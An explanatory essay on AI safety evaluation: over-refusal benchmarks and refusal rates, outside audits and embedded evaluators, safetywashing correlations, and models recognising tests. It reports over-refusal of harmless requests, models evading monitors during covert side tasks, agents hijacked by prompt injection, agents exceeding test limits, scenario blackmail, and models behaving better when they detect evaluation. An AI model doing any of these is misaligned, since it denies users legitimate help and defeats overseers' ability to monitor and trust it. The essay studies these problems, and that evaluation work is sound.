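One drawback of safety training is over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless requests. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, now part of HELM Safety, to measure it. They wrote 250 safe but dangerous-sounding prompts of ten kinds, together with 200 unsafe ones, and sorted the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues made a much larger test, OR-Bench. They used language models to rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones that still sounded risky, and other models to filter out any that were still harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts, about 1,000 of them especially hard. They added 600 harmful prompts so that a model couldn't do well by answering everything. Models that refused more of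 the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. This was strong evidence that developers were making models safer by making them less useful.

Recent models refuse far less often. Help Net Security reported that Haiku 5.5 refused 0.82% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. These requests were about sensitive topics, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. The figures are not directly comparable with Llama 2's 38% because the tests used different prompts.

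Even a low rate of refusing harmless requests can affect many people, because most people who ask about sensitive topics mean no harm. Suppose 1% of 100,000 such requests are harmful and the model refuses nearly all of those 1,000. If it also refused 0.82% of the 99,000 harmless requests, or about 810, almost half of its refusals would be mistakes. At Haiku 4.5's rate, it would refuse about 3,000 harmless requests, and three quarters of its refusals would be mistakes.

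The trade-off is hardest to avoid in computer security, where defenders and attackers ask for similar help. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks (dual-use tasks are useful to both defenders and attackers), but it also refused malicious requests least often. A security team might rank it first on the same results that might lead someone worried about criminals to rank it last.

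The differences in refusal rates are fairly small. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the coding test contains 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, and Anthropic runs each ten times. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the malicious requests, compared with 85.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 88.5% for Mythos 5.1. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 equals fewer than three of the 61 requests, so a slightly different set could reverse their order.

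Anthropic found the opposite change in an earlier model, Sonnet 5, which refused malicious security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more permitted ones. But a developer can sometimes improve both results, at least for models that start out doing badly on both. On the same test of 61 malicious and 61 permitted requests, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the malicious ones, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%.

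Tests of the bare model miss some of the over-refusal that users encounter in the product. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks in the product to an older model, Opus 4.8, and organisations whose biological research triggers the safeguards have to apply for an exemption. A researcher can therefore lose access to the better model even though it would have answered. According to the system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for now, while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests that its classifiers block. A useful measure of over-refusal would cover the whole product and count a switch to a weaker model as a partial refusal.

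Developers can also reduce this burden. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 5* that the classifiers on Opus 5 triggered 85% less often than those on the more capable Fable 5, partly because they let users analyse source code but blocked them from searching finished programs for flaws. Anthropic had also deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so some of the reduction came from the model being less dangerous.

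Safety criteria also delay releases. While a developer tests a model, users, including defenders who could be repairing software with it, go without its benefits. A careful developer may also lose customers to a less careful one. And testing can miss the most serious problems. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's. A critic could fairly conclude that the delay improved safety less than it appeared to. Anthropic instead responded by adding tests based on the incidents.

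The argument that safety is costly to developers is weaker when a safety measure also makes the product more useful. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or claims to have finished work it hasn't done, so fixing these faults improves the product. The argument applies mainly to safety measures that keep users from getting something they want.

### Whether capability work is already safety work

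Much of the harm from models comes from mistakes. A chatbot may give the wrong dose of a medicine, and a coding agent may misread an instruction and erase a database. More capable models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so ordinary capability research reduces harm without a separate safety criterion. It may also help with misuse, because a model needs skill to tell whether someone asking about poisons is a worried parent or intends to poison someone. On this view, making safety a core criterion would divert researchers from the work that has done most to make models safe.

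Some of Anthropic's results fit the argument. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 less well aligned than its more capable recent models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also reports that Opus 5.5, Anthropic's leading model in September 2026, had the best score of any model up to then on the company's automated audit of conduct. More capable models also seem better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. On a benchmark that gave attackers 15 attempts, they succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 7.1% of cases and against Opus 5.5 in 1.0%.

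But Anthropic trained all of these models and kept changing its safety training, so the results can't show that capability made the difference. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often than Mythos 5.1 in the simulated hacking exercise, even though Anthropic rated the two as similar in several dangerous skills. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain Mythos 5.1's improvement.

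A more capable model can also make more mistakes if it attempts more. Anthropic asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects, without internet access, and graded each response as right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than Sonnet 5 but also gave slightly more wrong answers. The additional right answers don't help someone who acts on a wrong medical answer.

The argument also doesn't cover harm that requires skill. Anthropic tested whether models could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching them. On one test, when the monitor could not read the models' reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Haiku succeeded less often partly because it declined to try and partly because it got caught. Capability work therefore plausibly reduces accidents while making deliberate harm easier. Determining which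 effect is larger for a given kind of harm requires comparing safety and capability scores across many models from different developers.

### Measuring, ranking and making release conditional

A developer can measure a property without ranking models by it, and buyers can rank models without anyone withholding one from the market. Critics often overlook these differences and aim these objections at safety criteria in general.

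These arguments give little reason not to measure safety and responsibility. The claim that capability work makes models safer needs safety measurements to support it, and researchers noticed that over-refusal was a general problem because they tested for it. A critic can still argue that a particular test wastes money, for instance because it gives a questionnaire to a model on its own when customers will use that model as an agent.

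Rankings are harder to defend because, as "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" argued, the right order depends on the user. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of harmful tasks when operating a computer, compared with 79.5% for Opus 5.5, but it was easier to attack with hidden instructions. A company that opens an agent to the public and worries about what its users will request has some reason to prefer Haiku. A company whose trusted staff use an agent to read email from strangers should probably prefer Opus. Each company could defend its ranking, even though they don't disagree about values.

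Requiring a model to pass a test before release needs the strongest justification, because a mistaken threshold can keep a useful model from everyone. The requirement is hard to justify for contested values such as political balance, where a failed test may show only that the tester and the developer disagree. It is much easier to justify for severe harms that almost everyone wants to prevent, as long as the test covers the product people will use.

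A dangerous capability matters less if attackers can already get it elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend judging marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other technology. They and a group of collaborators had earlier judged that openly released models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but a substantial risk of intimate images made without consent. Models have become much better at finding flaws since 2024, so the first judgement needs redoing. The method also works less well when many developers release similar models, because each can point to the others and claim to have added almost no risk.

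## The case for outside testing over developers' own reports

Some people who want language models evaluated for safety and responsibility as well as capability object mainly to developers doing the testing themselves. They don't trust a company to evaluate its own models, however good the tests are.

### The conflict of interest

A developer chooses the tests, can leave out bad results, and earns money from the release. It also controls the evidence others would need to check its claims.

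Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck. A developer that ran 20 independent tests would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one pass to publish. Readers who saw only that pass couldn't correct for the other 19 results.

A developer can also publish no safety results. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model v3.2, the system card did not mention any safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results, and that outsiders had no way to find out.

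Developers can be biased in this way without being dishonest. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for developers. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, he warned that companies without hard constraints can easily convince themselves to cut tests short to keep up with competitors. Current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic similarly wrote in 2024 that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*.

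Developers also write the rules they use to grade themselves. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Claude Opus 4 reached the third level after Anthropic had dropped the promise in its original form. Anthropic replied that it had changed in October 2024 how the levels worked, and that it still defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth.

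Companies sometimes stop themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety committee also formally asked twice for a model to be delayed and met no pushback, according to Zico Kolter, a committee member. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's governance, points out that these requests came to light at a trial and that the public still knows little about when or why the committee acted.

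### Testing by governments and independent groups

The most established remedy is testing shortly before release. The developer gives an outside group access to a nearly finished model, the group runs its own tests and reports back, and the developer decides what to change. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

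Outside testers find serious faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other defences made them useless. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. This attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product, so its account is good evidence that outsiders can find what a developer has missed.

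Government reviews can also affect a release. Fortune (2026) reports that officials found GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. OpenAI then had to postpone the model's general release and limit who could use each version.

But governments can be secretive too. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the framework that federal officials use to review frontier models. Government testers' access to models can also depend on politics. The Trump administration blocked American developers from giving models to the UK AI Security Institute, then lifted the block in autumn 2026, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

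Outside evaluators depend on the developer's cooperation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The developer may also control publication, which would let it suppress a bad result. METR (2026) disclosed that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

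Other researchers test models after release without an invitation. In March 2024, more than 200 people signed a letter asking developers for a "safe harbor" to protect good-faith research. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI* explains that the terms of service of companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta often prohibited such research. A company could sue a researcher or close their account, and losing the account could also end their other work on the model. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* adds that the signatories wanted direct channels for reporting flaws, so researchers wouldn't have to embarrass companies on social media to get a response.

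An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so a safe harbour needs conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting only people who follow established good practice. But this protection doesn't give anyone access to internal records or unreleased models.

### Auditing the whole company

Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, which promotes audits of AI companies. He and his co-authors define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company because a model can cause harm inside the company before it is released.

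Auditors would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal
- failures of information security, such as theft of a model
- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

For each one, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best standards. If a company claims to monitor every AI agent its staff use, testing the model can't confirm it, but an auditor could inspect the logs and interview employees about who responds to the alerts.

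The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditors do | Feasibility and recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice; a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Examine risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
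| AAL-3 | Examine the full range of systems and processes and take fewer claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verify enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A company that passed an AAL-1 audit could therefore still have deceived its auditors.

Access would increase with the level and scope of the audit. Auditors could examine the model's internal workings, training processes, governance records and how the company allocates computing power, and they could interview staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that the company won't hand over, though someone would have to check the summaries.

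An audit can go out of date within days if the company changes its model or safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would combine periodic reviews with automated monitoring, and would look again after a new release or a serious incident.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could be paid to do audits, so they too have an interest in the proposal. The paper's case also rests partly on comparisons with industries such as accounting and food, whose products change more slowly. Illinois will nevertheless require audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

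Readers of an audit also need information about the auditors. In 2025, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards", which would state the auditors' identities, backgrounds and conflicts of interest, what they examined, which methods they used and what access they had. A card would also explain how the auditors protected the process from interference and how others could review the work. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important parts of this information. Audit cards would make disclosures like METR's note about OpenAI's right of approval routine.

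### Evaluators inside the developer

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

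Six days after Amodei's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depended on their findings. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, doesn't appear to qualify. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

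People familiar with the negotiations over publication told Reuters that both developers were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares four of these arrangements, using details from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

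| Evaluator and developer | Task and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Examines risks, incidents and practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
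| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people spend four months studying whether models covertly work against their developer; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one large training run, which is narrower than what METR proposed. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

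Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements on thezvi but argued that they fell well short of Altman's pledge, and the terms support his view. The projects are short, OpenAI limits whom evaluators can talk to, and none of the projects checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes much closer to what the two executives promised.

Employees may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account.

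There is some evidence that working inside a company helps evaluators find faults. METR reports two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor the companies' internal AI agents. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Someone with access only to the public product couldn't have run these tests.

### Secrecy, time, money and staff

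Developers worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets, particularly to rivals that the same evaluators also assess. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture for this reason, and that even other METR staff who work with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work. The worry is reasonable, since METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes that nobody obtained sensitive information.

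Redacting only categories of information agreed beforehand is a good compromise, as long as evaluators can say when they think a redaction is unjustified. But trade secrets can also be evidence of risk. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted parts of the report, but METR and Redwood stood by their findings.

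Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train a model to pass. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google couldn't see an evaluator's prompts.

Some findings could help people build weapons or carry out attacks. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. Outside testers therefore need containment at least as strict as the developer's.

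Evaluators can only partly make up for short testing periods. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* considers doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but acknowledges that nobody has settled how similar the proxy must be to the released model. Embedded evaluators can start during training, which should help more.

An auditor that depends on fees from developers has a reason to please them. Nonprofits can avoid these fees by raising money elsewhere, as METR did when it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standards miss other pressures, including pending job offers, donors with stakes in AI companies and the hope of future access.

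METR says that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it challenged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but stands by its conclusions. None of the four companies could veto the public report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left.

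Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. They also want an official body to oversee the auditors. These measures would reduce the influence of money and job offers, but auditors would still depend on the developer's goodwill for access unless they had a right to it.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that most of the people with the expertise work for the developers. Auditors will have to recruit from them, so long waiting periods would make the shortage worse. Accreditation and joint teams could help, but training new auditors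 takes time.

Even well-qualified outsiders must use immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results apply beyond the settings tested. Developers' own tests have the same weakness, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to outside tests.

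## Whether safety can be measured apart from capability

Outside testing removes the developer's influence over a result, but it doesn't make the test good. If a safety test mostly measures general capability, even an honest outside tester will report that the more capable model is safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measures how often safety tests have this problem.

### How the safetywashing study works

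Ren and colleagues began by giving each model a single capability score. They took its results on 12 benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medical exams and common sense, and standardised them:

z = (the model's score − the average score) ÷ the standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the models' scores spread. Standardizing the scores gives every benchmark an average of 0 and the same spread, so one with unusually scattered scores can't dominate the rest.

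They then used principal component analysis, a method for summarising many measurements in a few. It finds the weighted sum of the 12 standardised scores that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation.) This sum is the first principal component, and its value for a model is that model's capability score:

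capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This one number will capture most of the differences between models if those that are good at mathematics are also good at most other things. It explained 78.3% of the variance in benchmark scores among 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 70.8% among 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. Mixtral 8x22B, a large chat model, scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

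Finally, they compared the capability scores with each safety benchmark using Spearman's rank correlation. This statistic ignores the size of the gaps between models and depends only on their order. It is 1 if two tests rank the models identically, −1 if one ranking reverses the other, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σ means adding up over all the models. Take five models and two imaginary safety tests:

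| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test X | Rank on test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

On test X, only B and C swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On test Y they add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. With only five models, a random order would give 0.3 or more about a third of the time, so test Y provides almost no evidence of a link with capability.

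### Which safety scores followed capability

Ren and colleagues arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, and reported correlations as percentages. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
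| Ethics | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with a clear answer | 76.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, questions without enough information | −37.3% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Jailbreak resistance | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |

MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations that other language models grade, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. Both measure how well a model satisfies its users, which some researchers call alignment. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues concluded that MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were much like any other capability benchmark.

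That comparison is a little unfair to the preference tests. The 67.5% is an average over pairs of single benchmarks, while the 78.7% is MT-Bench's correlation with a summary of 12 benchmarks, which should contain less noise. A typical capability benchmark correlates at about 84% with the summary (the square root of 0.708), partly because the summary includes it. MT-Bench is therefore slightly less tied to capability than a typical capability benchmark, and Chatbot Arena considerably less, though the overlap is still large.

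The ethics results depended on what the benchmark tested. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise everyday moral considerations, which takes knowledge, and more capable models scored higher on it. MACHIAVELLI scores a model's choices in text adventure games. The sycophancy test measures how often a model repeats the user's preferred answer, and more capable models did this more often.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its scores correlated with capability as strongly as those of many exams, which suggests that it mostly measures whether a model knows the facts. It doesn't isolate the separate problem of a model that knows the truth and lies about it.

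The choice of formula can decide whether a safety score follows capability. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but its stated confidence is always 80%, while another is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is always 60%. The second is perfectly calibrated but has the worse Brier score, 0.24 compared with 0.10, because the score also depends on accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier scores and accuracy. When they measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

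They judged that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely followed capability. They recommended reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark, because researchers' intuitions about which tests were distinct from capability had been unreliable.

### What follows from a high or low correlation

A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that makes fewer dosage errors is safer for patients, even if it improved only because it learned more medicine. Ren and colleagues accept this, but conclude that if a problem is likely to shrink as models improve anyway, safety researchers should probably work on something else. A hospital choosing a model today should still look at dosage errors, even if later models are likely to make fewer.

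Even highly correlated rankings can differ in real ways. A correlation of 78.7% means the two rankings share about 62% of their variance (0.787²). Some of the other 38% is noise, but some may reflect differences in safety that capability doesn't predict.

The study also cannot show that capability caused the higher scores, because developers that can afford more computing power probably also spend more on safety training. It covers a wide range of models, and differences in capability will affect scores on almost any test that compares a tiny model with one hundreds of times larger. The correlation would probably be weaker among the few leading models that a large customer is choosing between.

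A low correlation with capability is even easier to misread. Ren and colleagues warn that it is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would also have a correlation near zero. With 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±39% about one time in 20. Several of the bias and jailbreak results are within that range, so they are consistent with no relationship.

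WMDP asks questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, and a model gets a better safety score by answering more of them wrong. Ren and colleagues consider tests that correlate strongly and negatively with capability safe from safetywashing, since a developer can't improve the score by making the model more capable. But a ranking with a correlation of −87.5% is as predictable from capability as one with +87.5%. Across ordinary models, WMDP is therefore close to a capability test with the sign reversed, though it is useful for checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model.

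*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) defends negative correlations of this kind. It argues that safety benchmarks should assess a model's potential for harm, so GPT-5 may rightly score worse than GPT-2, which couldn't help design a weapon. This is reasonable, but a high safety score can then reflect a lack of skill on one benchmark and skill on another. Averaging the two scores would partly cancel out the effect of capability without measuring anything else.

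### Results from newer models

Two studies from 2026 broadly support the safetywashing finding and show its limits. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped benchmarks described as measuring the same thing, then checked whether those benchmarks ranked the models similarly. They set aside eight benchmarks, four because most models scored close to the best one and four because answer formatting had distorted the results.

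Capability benchmarks ranked models similarly whatever their labels. Rankings on reasoning tests, for example, correlated with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as with each other. Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently even when they shared a label, and for refusal and bias many correlations were near or below zero. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, positively or negatively, with capability than with rankings on other tests of the same concept. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

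BBQ shows how a bias test can measure reasoning ability instead. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The passage doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it's unknown. A model that answers "John" may be following a stereotype or just reasoning badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. They report BBQ's separate bias score less often.

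Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove that any of them is bad. Bias against women in hiring and bias against a religion in moderation may be separate faults, so good tests of the two needn't agree. But if the faults are separate, a developer can't use one bias score to support a general claim about bias.

The way testers score answers also affected the rankings. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge were especially likely to produce similar rankings. Ren and colleagues built their capability score mostly from questions with a fixed right answer, while jailbreak tests usually involve judging free text. This difference in format may explain some of the apparent independence of jailbreak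 resistance from capability.

Over-refusal was the clearest exception to the overlap with capability, and it rose with refusal of harmful requests, as in OR-Bench. Desai and colleagues tested whether one trait could predict a model's answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate traits could. Using two traits improved the predictions far more for the pairing of refusal and over-refusal than for any other pairing. A developer can make a model more cautious without making it more capable, and these tests detect the change.

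People want a safe model to be cautious, but they also want it to tell harmful situations from harmless ones, which looks more like a skill. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model labels 571 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records correctly labeled safe correlated at only 0.16. The apparent link between safety judgment and capability therefore depended on how the same answers were scored.

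R-Judge's main score, F1, also rewards a useless strategy. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

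Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. Across 18 models, the share of safe R-Judge records that a model did not flag as unsafe had a correlation of only 0.02 with its safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful work.

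Their best evidence that safety is partly separate from capability comes from adjusting for models' scores on knowledge tests. After this adjustment, models from different companies still differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks and how often they chose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. The company that made a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the fictional scenarios and more than half in jailbreak resistance. These shares are rough because each company contributed only a few models, but they are hard to explain if safety scores measure only capability.

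### When a model recognises a test

Even a safety measure separated from capability would overstate how safely models behave in use if they behaved better when they recognized that they were being tested. Comparing benchmarks would not reveal this difference between tests and use.

In 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that the model openly showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time in an automated audit, much more often than earlier models. When Anthropic suppressed some of the internal patterns associated with recognising artificial scenarios, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases behaved worse. It was still at least as well aligned as its predecessors, so awareness explained only part of the improvement. Anthropic also thought the cause might be innocent, since recognising a test may simply remind the model of its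 ethical principles.

The rates seem to have grown. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples when the model was set to reason at length, though the tests were different, so this isn't directly comparable with the 13%. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned. According to thezvi, Google found much more awareness in Gemini 4 Argon than in earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence about how much it affected the results.

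Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the difficult situations it recognises as tests and 10% of all others. If it recognises 40% of tests, its measured rate will be 6.8%. If a later version recognises 80%, the measured rate will fall to 3.6%, although its conduct in real use hasn't changed. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so safety could also appear to rise with capability when it hasn't.

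Most of these figures are probably too low, because they count only the awareness a model states, and a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Newer models also have more control over their written reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases in one set of tests, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fall in stated awareness would therefore be weak evidence that a model had stopped noticing tests.

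A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always change the result. OpenAI distinguishes between a model reasoning about how a test will be graded or monitored and a model acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to show. Only the second makes a score wrong. A few days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be considered together with the findings on awareness. The company has also acknowledged that awareness has influenced some alignment results.

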